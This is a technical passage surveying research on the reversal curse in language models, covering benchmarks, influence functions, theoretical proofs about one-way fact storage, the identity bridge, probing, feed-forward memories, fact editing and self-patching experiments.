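Asking for neighboring lines of a text avoids the difference in fame, because both lines come from the same work. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked it for the next or preceding sentence. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar test on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems.

| Test | Next line | Preceding line |
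|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 | 65.9% | 0.8% |
| Chinese poems, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Chinese poems, Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |

The models did much better on the poems, perhaps because people quote and discuss famous lines of poetry in many settings, while the sentences of a novel nearly always appear in their original order. Both tests measure only verbatim memorization.

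GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one indirectly, by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li think this works because Bible text on the web has verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model can go from a verse to its number and back. *RECALL* (2025) studies other natural patterns in pre-training text that partly offset the reversal curse.

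### Which training passages affect an answer

Researchers at Anthropic found evidence of the same limitation by a different method. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much a given training passage affects a pre-trained model's answer. An influence function asks what would happen to the model's weights, and so to the probability of the answer, if the passage had slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model for every passage would cost far too much, so they used an approximation:

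influence of passage z = −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(z) is the loss on the passage. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes as each weight changes. G describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The influence is large and positive if the weight change that makes the passage more likely also makes the answer more likely.

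For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues also wrote passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Passages that mentioned the office first strongly influenced the answer "Zorald Pfaff", even when worded quite differently, while passages that put the name first had much less influence.

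When the researchers deleted the office from a name-first passage, the passage kept what little influence it had. The passage seems to have made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without linking the name to the presidency.

Translation showed the same effect. When a 52-billion-parameter model translated English into Mandarin, the most influential passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first cut the influence of these passages by at least a factor of ten. In a separate example, the same change reduced the influence from 0.116 to 0.030, slightly above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

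These results complement the fine-tuning experiments because they concern models that had gone through ordinary pre-training on a large and varied corpus. They rest on several approximations, however:

- The formula describes small changes around the finished model. It would miss any larger reorganization during training that might let a model generalize across word orders, a possibility that Grosse and colleagues explicitly leave open.
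- They simplified G, which is too large to compute exactly, and included only some of the model's layers.
- They searched only a fraction of the pre-training corpus, so they probably missed some influential passages. This doesn't affect the tests on passages they wrote themselves.

### Why more data does not remove the gap

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that larger training sets won't eliminate the problem, even though a larger corpus is more likely to state each fact in both orders. The reason is how word frequencies are distributed. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Any corpus, however large, will therefore contain facts that appear only once, and so in only one order.

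A fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. Few pages mention a famous actor's mother, and people almost never quote the lines of a well-known song in reverse order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the US anthem. It gave the line about the rockets and bombs, which comes one line too early, although it could recite the two correct lines in order.

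The argument shows that some facts will always be one-sided, but not how many of them users will ask about. A larger corpus also adds mentions of facts that used to be rare, so the gap can move to more obscure facts as models improve.

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested the role of frequency using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They counted how often each name appeared in 11 terabytes of text, then asked the models yes-or-no questions about relations that hold in both directions, such as whether one person is married to another.

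When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000 times, the 32-billion-parameter model recognized 70.9% of the marriages if the question put the famous spouse first, and 45.0% if it put the other spouse first. The gap of about 26 points shrank to 18 when the rarer name appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 times, and to 9 when it appeared between 10,000 and 100,000 times. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. The pattern was similar for siblings and twin towns, but the order hardly mattered for places that share a border.

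One would expect this if text about a couple usually names the famous spouse first. He et al. think so too, but they counted how often names appear, not the order in which they appear together. Frequency and order could therefore still be separate causes. The questions also contained both names, so they tested whether the model could recognize a fact rather than recall it.

This suggests that the difference in fame matters a lot in the parent test. It also fits the word-frequency argument, since the gap is widest when one of the names is rare.

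### Tests of newer models

The 2023 scores are for models that companies have long since replaced. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports the most thorough recent test, of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Forward questions follow the order of the Wikipedia text. In one, the model must name the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. In the reverse question, the model is given the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson, and must name the band.

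The main comparison uses only facts that a model had stored, meaning it could supply the missing entity when given the preceding Wikipedia text. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reverse ones correctly. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. The check for stored facts has the same answer as the forward question, so it could favor that direction, but the gap remained when the researchers included all the facts.

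Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap for GPT-5. Its score rose about 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, leaving a gap of 2 points. Reasoning also narrowed the gap for most other models, but not for the small open Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to think step by step.

These questions need only one fact, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models answer simple questions they otherwise almost never get right. One explanation is that a model writes down related facts, which then make the answer easier to recall. But a model that invents one of these intermediate facts is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

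*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference for any model, so for facts learned from a huge corpus, the order matters more than the wording. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when they were multiple-choice, as Lin and colleagues had found for some of the invented celebrities. The paper concludes that models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But as in the earlier experiment, a model could instead be checking each option in the forward direction.

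The drop in the gap from 46 points in 2023 to 9, or 2 with reasoning, overstates the progress because Wikipedia facts are better documented than the names of celebrities' parents, and the reverse questions often include an extra clue to make the answer unique. For instance, a question about which film premiered at a festival also names the director. Rarer facts remain harder even for the best models. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

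For well-documented facts, the gap in leading models is now modest, and reasoning removes most of it. The gap is probably larger for obscure facts, and models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 may have narrowed it further. These tests were all closed-book, so the models couldn't look anything up. A chatbot that searches the web can put a page with both names in its prompt. Even GPT-3 could reverse facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, but a chatbot that relies on search has to find the right page first.

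### How people compare

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most can recite the alphabet quickly but are slow to do it in reverse, and psychologists have found the same difficulty with newly memorized lists. In a 1995 experiment that Berglund and colleagues cite, changing the visual and spatial layout affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people use different mental processes for the two.

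A memorized list is more like the sentences of a novel than a fact about someone's mother, so these experiments are only loosely comparable to most of the tests above. Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose Chinese idioms and poems for some of their tests of GPT-4 because many high-school graduates in China would find them easy even in reverse. Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people fail at backward recall as completely as the fine-tuned models did with the invented celebrities.

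## Why a low training loss forces neither question answering nor reversal

A training step moves a model's weights slightly in the direction that makes the training document more likely. The same movement changes the probability of every other text, including the answer to a question about the document. For a small step of size η, calculus gives

change in log P(answer | question) ≈ η × (g_document · g_question)

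Here g_document is the gradient of the document's log-probability, and g_question is the gradient of the answer's log-probability given the question. The dot is the inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles. Training on a document can therefore fail to help with a question because the loss has saturated, which shrinks the document's gradient to almost nothing, or because the two gradients are at right angles. Theories of the reversal curse are mostly about the angle between the gradients.

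### Loss saturation

To produce probabilities, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is

p − 1

The minus sign means that training raises the correct token's logit, and the size of the gradient, 1 − p, determines how strongly. That size is almost 1 when p is near 0, but only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The gradients on the wrong tokens' logits have the opposite sign, and their sizes also add up to 1 − p. Weights affect the loss only through the logits, so the weights' gradients tend to shrink in proportion to 1 − p.

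The push on a token, 1 − p, is never more than its loss, −ln p, so the average push cannot exceed the average loss. A perplexity that rounds to 1.00 means a loss below about 0.005, so the average push is less than half a percent of its maximum. If by then the model predicts the name of the editor of *Oppenheimer* from the few words just before it, linking the name to the film's title would make the fact much easier to extract but would barely lower the loss.

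Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) point out in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard code rounds even the small remaining gradient on the correct token to exactly zero once that token's logit is far enough above the others. In the 16-bit format bf16, this happens at a probability of about 0.996. The gradients on the wrong tokens stay nonzero, so learning does not stop completely.

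Small gradients can still produce large steps. The popular optimizer Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Barron and colleagues show that if all the gradients shrink together, the steps stay close to full size until the gradients fall to around 10⁻⁸, Adam's usual cut-off. A small set of documents that the model can already recite may therefore keep changing the weights. A recited document has much less effect when it shares a batch with documents that the model still predicts badly, because their larger gradients raise the average that Adam divides by.

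Models can also improve on new examples long after they have memorized the training data, a phenomenon called grokking. In one of Barron and colleagues' runs, a network's test accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 61% to 85% after the gradient on its training answers had fallen below a ten-millionth. That was a small network on an artificial task, but Jiang and colleagues also found that Llama-2's question-answering accuracy varied among runs that had all reached a perplexity of 1.

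Saturation therefore removes most of the pressure to store a fact in a more usable form, though the model may still do so. It is a poor explanation of the reversal curse, because the reverse probability also fails to rise early in training, when the gradient is close to its maximum.

### One order out of many

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a text's joint probability can be factored in many orders. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, so a ten-token text has 3,628,800. Ordinary training fits only the left-to-right order.

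Take a corpus about two married couples, and shorten each sentence to the wife's name followed by the husband's. "Alice Bob" and "Carol Dan" appear equally often. The probability of "Alice Bob" is then 1/2 in either order:

left to right: P(Alice first) × P(Bob second | Alice first) = 1/2 × 1

right to left: P(Bob second) × P(Alice first | Bob second) = 1/2 × 1

Training fits only the factors in the upper line. A model could reach the lowest possible training loss and still give Alice and Carol the same probability when prompted with "Bob".

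The model has the information it needs. By Bayes' rule, we can score each wife by multiplying the probability of her name by the probability of Bob after it. Alice gets 1/2 × 1 and Carol gets 1/2 × 0, so the answer is Alice. But this takes a separate calculation for each candidate, which a single next-token prediction does not include. The reasoning models that Chaudhry and colleagues trained did something similar when they listed the celebrities they could recall and checked each one's description.

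The argument also applies to the perplexity curse. In biographies with a fixed sentence order, training fits P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, …), while answering a question about the employer requires P(employer | name). Shuffling the sentences sometimes puts the employer right after the name, which trains P(employer | name) directly. This may be why shuffling helped so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

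Kitouni and colleagues tested the idea on artificial pairs of keys and values. A left-to-right model answered all of the forward queries and none of the reverse ones. The experiments with invented celebrities had left open whether ordinary documents would produce the same failure. Kitouni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on real Wikipedia passages and asked it about pairs of entities in them. It scored 21% on questions that followed the order of the passage and about 5% on reversed ones. Its reverse score was about the same when fine-tuning began, so the passages taught it almost nothing in that direction. Models trained on many orders did better in reverse, as a later section describes.

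The factorization argument proves only that a left-to-right model can be inconsistent across orders, not that it will be, and Kitouni and colleagues claim no more than that. Also, "Bob's wife is Alice" is a different sentence from "Alice's husband is Bob", not the same words in another order. Even a model that was consistent across every order of its training sentences would have to learn that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" to infer one from the other.

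### Why the reverse weight does not move

To show that training really does leave the reverse direction alone, one has to follow the weights step by step. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, did so for two simplified models. (The 2026 study of fathers and sons is by a different group, Zhu, Liu and colleagues.)

The simpler model takes a single token as input. Each token has a fixed vector, known as its embedding, and one trainable matrix Θ holds everything the model learns:

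logit of y after x = xᵀ Θ y

The clearest case uses one-hot vectors, in which each token has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Θ is then a table with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. A step of training on "Alice Bob" changes only Alice's row:

change in Alice's row = η × (1 for Bob and 0 for the rest, minus the current probabilities)

With four names and an untrained table, every probability is 1/4. A step with η = 1 adds 0.75 to the entry for Bob in Alice's row and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other three. The model's prediction after "Bob" depends on Bob's row, which training on this sentence never changes. The gradients of "Alice Bob" and "Bob Alice" fall in different rows, so their inner product is zero.

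Zhu and colleagues extend this to random vectors with many dimensions, which are almost at right angles to one another. Their training data state all the other pairs in both orders, so the model has examples of reversal to learn from. They prove that, with high probability,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at start)^ε

where ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value leaves the reverse loss at no less than 93% of its own. This also holds if Θ comes from earlier training, provided that the model's initial predictions for the new facts are close to random guesses.

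Zhu and colleagues' other model is a one-layer transformer. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and their attention mechanism sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Each sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. They prove that the probability of each trained fact approaches 1, while the probability of a missing reversal never exceeds that of a random guess, 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

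Much of the result comes from a simplification in this model. The last input token, the relation, does not attend to itself, so the prediction depends only on the entity. The model therefore can't distinguish "Bob's wife is" from "Bob's husband is", and couldn't apply a rule about inverse relations even if it had learned one. It is in effect another table with one row per entity, and training never updates Bob's row.

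The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" raises the entry for B in A's row and the entry for C in B's row, but not the entry for C in A's row. This matches the trouble Dai and colleagues' models had chaining two newly learned facts.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a 24-layer model from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Across ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but predicted the missing reversals no better than chance. The logits for the missing direction stayed near zero. In smaller experiments, the embeddings of different entities also became nearly orthogonal, much as the proofs assume.

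That assumption matters, because when the researchers gave the entities in each chain a shared token, somewhat like a family name, the model could chain facts it otherwise could not. Real names and descriptions often share words or associations, which may be why Lampinen and colleagues saw some correct reversals after fine-tuning on richer articles.

### A block of zeros

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that can use the relation. It gives equal attention to the entity and the relation, so apart from a constant factor of one half,

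logits = W × (entity vector + relation vector), with W = W_O W_Vᵀ

Training adjusts the two matrices W_O and W_V, whose product is W. Each name has a one-hot vector, as does the relation "husband". The vector for "wife" is the vector for "husband" with the sign flipped, which idealizes the finding that relations in trained models often correspond to directions. The inverse relationship between "husband" and "wife" is therefore built into the model before training.

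Once such a model gets every training example right, making its weights larger lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing while their direction settles. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem that identifies this direction. The theorem concerns the matrices that give each correct answer a lead, or margin, of at least 1 over every wrong answer. During training, the direction of the weight matrix W approaches that of the matrix in this set with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimizing this norm favors matrices built from few independent patterns. The matrix with the smallest norm is called the max-margin solution because, when scaled to a fixed nuclear norm, it has the largest possible margin.

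The result says where the slow training after saturation leads, and for two facts one can write out the answer. Suppose the model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". Working through Ma and colleagues' equations gives this W, with a column for each input and a row for each output:

| Output | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
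| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Dan | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

For "Alice's husband is", we add the columns for Alice and "husband". Bob scores 3/4 and everyone else scores −1/4, so Bob leads by exactly 1. For "Bob's wife is", we subtract the "husband" column from Bob's column. Alice and Carol both score 1/6, while Bob and Dan score −1/6. The model has learned to favor the wives over the husbands, but not to favor Alice over Carol.

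The reverse facts would have to be in the upper part of the columns for Bob and Dan, but that block is all zeros because no training example requires a nonzero entry there. The model therefore can't reverse a fact, even though it has learned that "wife" reverses "husband". Ma and colleagues prove that the tie occurs for any number of couples, two or more, if the max-margin solution is unique.

### The identity bridge

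Ma and colleagues then add "identity bridge" sentences, a term from earlier work on two-step reasoning, which link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". These sentences don't include any information about who is married to whom. In the theory, the identity relation has a vector of zeros because "husband" followed by "wife" leads back to the same person.

To see why these sentences help, consider how strongly each name in a couple favors each name in the same couple over its counterpart in the other couple. This takes four numbers:

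| Output | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | f | g |
| Bob | l | m |

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1, and g represents the reverse fact. When the training data contains only forward facts, f and m are zero in the best solution, and this grid adds 1 + |g| to the nuclear norm. This contribution is smallest when g = 0.

The identity sentences require f and m to be at least 1 as well. When f, l and m all equal 1, the grid's nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, if g is 0, but only 2 if g is 1. Including the reverse fact therefore makes the grid simpler, because its two columns become identical and form one pattern instead of two.

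The other margin requirements keep g below 1. Solving the whole problem for the same two couples gives, to two decimals:

| Output | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

For "Bob's wife is", Alice now scores 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dan −1.14. Alice's score is the highest by 0.44, although the model was never trained to predict her name from Bob's. Ma and colleagues prove that the right answer scores highest for any number of couples greater than one, again if the solution is unique.

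The result depends on W being a product of two trained matrices. If W were trained as a single matrix, long training would favor a small sum of squared entries instead of a small nuclear norm. The identity sentences would then leave Alice and Carol tied.

### The identity bridge in a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues found the jump from near zero to about 50% on reverse queries in Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained model. They used two tasks, one about husbands and wives and one about parents and children, each with 100 randomly matched pairs of names. The results were similar on both.

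The wording of the added sentences was critical. When the researchers added the plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. The version that worked used three kinds of training sentence:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice."
- "The name of Bob is Bob."

Ma and colleagues show that, in their one-layer model, this amounts to a different task. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the model learns that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. Similarly, a model might learn that two people live in Japan and that one speaks Japanese, and infer that the other does too.

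"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" arguably comes close to stating the reverse fact. If the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, this sentence trains it to name Alice as Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues are right that they never trained on the reversed sentence, since Bob's name never comes before Alice's, but their sentence still contains the reverse relation and the right answer. Someone also has to write such a sentence for every fact, which would take more work for a company's manuals than for a list of couples.

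The model also learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it answered "Bob" when asked for the wife of Bob. Within a few steps it did this nearly every time, then much less often, then gradually more often again. With the plain identity sentences, it ended up doing this about 60% of the time.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, also favors a small nuclear norm, so it should raise accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45. In another, accuracy depended even more on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. The theory assumes one-token names and doesn't explain this drop.

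### How much the theories explain

The theories make very different assumptions:

| Argument | Model | Names and relations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization | Any left-to-right model | No restriction | Reverse queries may fail |
| Zhu and colleagues, single matrix | One-token input, no layers | One token each, with nearly perpendicular vectors | Reverse loss hardly falls |
| Zhu and colleagues, transformer | One layer, ignores the relation | One token each, weights start at zero | Reverse accuracy stays at chance |
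| Ma and colleagues | One layer, equal attention | One token each, one-hot; "wife" is the opposite of "husband" | A tie without the identity bridge, success with it |

None of the proofs covers a pretrained model with many layers. The evidence for such models comes from experiments, some of which conflict with the simplest reading of the theory.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers from scratch with a separate embedding for each entity. The training data gave some facts in both orders and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the facts given in one order, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so 1 would mean that the correct answer always came first. Even one-layer models did well, so the failure that Zhu and colleagues prove must come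 from their simplifications, not from having a single layer.

It is less clear why their 24-layer model also failed. It was trained on 140 pairs in both orders, while Wang and Sun's models were trained on at least 2,500 entities for up to three million steps. But Coda-Forno and colleagues' small model failed despite having far more examples, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

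The way models represent names may contribute to the reversal curse. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and had the models predict the names, accuracy on reversals dropped to 0.0%. They suggest two causes and relate both to the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information into one concept. The first is that a transformer represents a person differently when the person's name is in the input than when it predicts the name, and nothing links the two representations. The second is that similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so an update about one person also disturbs what the model has stored about others.

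To support this theory, they built a model that predicts entities' internal representations instead of tokens. The model could reverse facts, though it did worse when more entities shared parts of their names. The theory remains a conjecture, and the model's design required knowing in advance where each entity's representation would be. But the theory suggests another way to understand the identity bridge, since "The name of Bob is Bob" links Bob as an input to Bob as an output.

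The proofs also explain little about the perplexity curse, because each fact in them has only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people made facts about others far easier to extract. A table with separate rows can't explain this result, because training on one person wouldn't help with another. Explaining it requires a model that uses some of the same machinery to look up different facts. The next section describes attempts to find where models store facts.

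These theories are even harder to apply to multiple-choice questions. The models that Lin and colleagues tested may have picked the right name by checking each option in the forward direction. The one-layer models in the proofs cannot make that comparison, so the proofs neither predict nor contradict the result.

The models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about facts learned with the description first. This counts against the simpler explanation that they pick the name that appeared with the description in training, which Lin and colleagues point out would work just as well for those facts. Training had clearly strengthened the link from description to name, since the models could answer open questions about the same facts, so a theory based only on which links training strengthens would predict success on the multiple-choice questions too. Lin and colleagues' idea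 that models start their recall from names fits this failure better, but it doesn't explain how next-token training produces this tendency.

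## Measurements inside trained models

The proofs about reversal cover networks far simpler than the models people use. To find out what happens in a full-sized model, researchers examine the numbers it computes as it processes text. After each layer, a transformer has a long vector for every token in the text, here called the token's state. Each layer changes these states a little, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final state.

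### Reading facts from a model's states

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as a person's employer, from a trained model's internal state. The model stays almost unchanged while the probe is trained. If a very simple probe succeeds, the state contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

Allen-Zhu and Li probed models trained on invented biographies just before each of the six facts in a text. At each point, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict each fact that had not yet appeared.

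When the model had trained on one biography per person with a fixed sentence order, the probes identified the employer only about 2% of the time at the earlier positions, but 99.5% of the time at the last word before the employer. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was already 99.9% at the first position, before the text had stated any fact.

This supports the explanation that the model predicts the employer from the facts before it, not from the name. A question contains only the name, and fine-tuning on questions about other people doesn't link that name to the employer.

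Results from partial changes to the text fit the same explanation. The employer could be read at the first place 5.5% of the time when the text had five rewordings in a fixed order, and this rose to 97.0% with five random orders of the same sentences. Both figures are close to the share of employer questions that these models later answered.

The position probes can mislead, however. With a single shuffled biography per person, they identified the employer 21.4% of the time at the first position, though the model could answer almost no questions about employers. This is probably because one in six shuffled biographies begins with the employer, and in those cases the probe detects a word the model is about to write.

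Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added query probes, in which the model is given only a person's full name between a start and an end marker. A linear classifier then predicts each fact from the model's state at the end marker. Across the different versions of the biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. The same was true for their BERT-style model.

Part of this match is built in, since the probe and the question both test whether a fact can be retrieved from a name. But the match does show that the failure begins at the name rather than with the wording of the question. Letting the position probes slightly adjust the model's attention weights did not significantly improve their accuracy.

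A successful probe shows that information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. Just before the employer in the fixed-order biographies, a probe predicted the work city with 69.1% accuracy, up from 13.0% one sentence earlier. The state there already contains the employer, which determines the city, so the probe may be inferring the city from the employer. A failed probe is also limited evidence that a fact is absent, because the fact could be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

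Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training text, so they can say that varied text causes both effects: probes can read facts about a person from the model's activations at that person's name, and the model answers questions about those facts correctly. The probes alone don't prove that the first effect causes the second.

### Feed-forward layers as one-way stores

Probes show where a fact is readable, but not which weights put it there. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token's state separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe them as a kind of lookup store:

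output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming state, and each learned key vector kᵢ is paired with a learned value vector vᵢ. The function f sets negative matches to zero. The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output.

Geva and colleagues studied what text activates the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and found the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing read these passages and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often just ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

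The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the word following the passage that most strongly activated the value's key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Each passage also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual value's top prediction. So a fact is probably spread over many key-value pairs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents lookup as one interpretation of these layers.

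Geva and colleagues didn't study reversal, but the formula suggests why it would fail. A pair whose key matches "Daphne Barrington" and whose value favors the title of her film has no effect when the input is the film. To produce her name from the film, the model needs another pair whose key matches the film, much as training on Alice never changes Bob's row of the table in Zhu and colleagues' proof.

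### Editing a fact in one direction

Model editing is one way to test this explanation. An editing method changes one fact in a trained model and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. ROME, a well-known method, rewrites the value that a feed-forward layer returns for the subject's name.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, edited facts in one direction and asked about them in the other. For example, they changed "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", then asked for the capital of England. A consistent model would now say Paris. They have since extended the work to newer models, including Llama 3 8B:

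| Method, Llama 3 8B | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit, a newer editing method | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The test is harder than an ordinary reversal because the model already has an answer. Xu and colleagues kept only edits for which the model originally gave the correct answer, here London. An edited model could have learned something about Paris and still rank London above it. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model got only about half of the open questions right, and in most of its errors it gave the old answer.

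Competition from the old answer can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues also measured the probability of the new answer to the reverse question, and for most methods it stayed the same or fell after the edit.

A more serious objection is that ROME and similar methods are designed to write to the subject's key, so their edits may be more one-sided than facts the model learned through ordinary training. But plain fine-tuning, which does not choose a key this way, also failed.

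In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited facts in two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use text on both sides of a gap. Even in these models, editing a fact only in the forward direction left scores on reverse questions at about 22% and 20%, the same as before the edit. Editing the fact in the reverse direction as well raised the scores to 42% and 73%.

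In one of the models, each question was scored by how much of an edit it activates, with 1 meaning a perfect match with the key. Rewordings of the edited fact averaged about 0.61, and reverse questions only 0.08. Adding a reverse key raised the average for reverse questions to 0.56. So reading text in both directions is not enough to make an edit work in both directions.

### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

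If a model stores facts in only one direction, the reversed fact is missing. When a model fails a question that chains two facts, the information might be present but in the wrong place. Dai and colleagues tested this possibility in 2026, in the study where models learned new facts almost perfectly but could rarely combine two of them.

The facts came from two databases, one biomedical and one of academic papers. Before training, the models could answer only 4–6% of the questions about these facts. In one biomedical example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The chained question is "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" The study's other questions have an answer that two facts share. The training data for these questions also included distracting facts, such as a drug's side effect.

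Dai and colleagues looked for the missing information with a procedure they call self-patching:

1. Give the model the chained question and save the state of the word "embryo" at one layer.
2. Give it the same question again, but at another layer replace that word's state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Moving the state adds no outside information to the model. If the move produces the right answer, the state was already useful at its original layer but was not available where the later computation could use it.

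After Dai and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 biomedical facts, the model recalled 99.6% of them but correctly answered only 12.4% of the chained questions. Self-patching raised accuracy on the chained questions to 50.4%, and from 6.8% to 31.0% for the academic facts. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason in two written steps, and patching in the state from an unrelated question.

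| Chained biomedical questions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Written reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| State from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| The question's own state, best pair of layers | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

The last row counts a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and finding that pair requires knowing the answer. The 3B model has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 pairs to try for each question. Dai and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound.

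The comparison with unrelated states is also uneven, because those states were written only into the layer they came from, which gives at most 36 chances per question in the 3B model. On the questions about a shared answer, unrelated states still produced roughly a third to two-thirds of the gain, depending on the model, so disturbing the model sometimes helps regardless of what the state contains. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 77.4% to 89.0% with an unrelated state and to 95.6% with its own.

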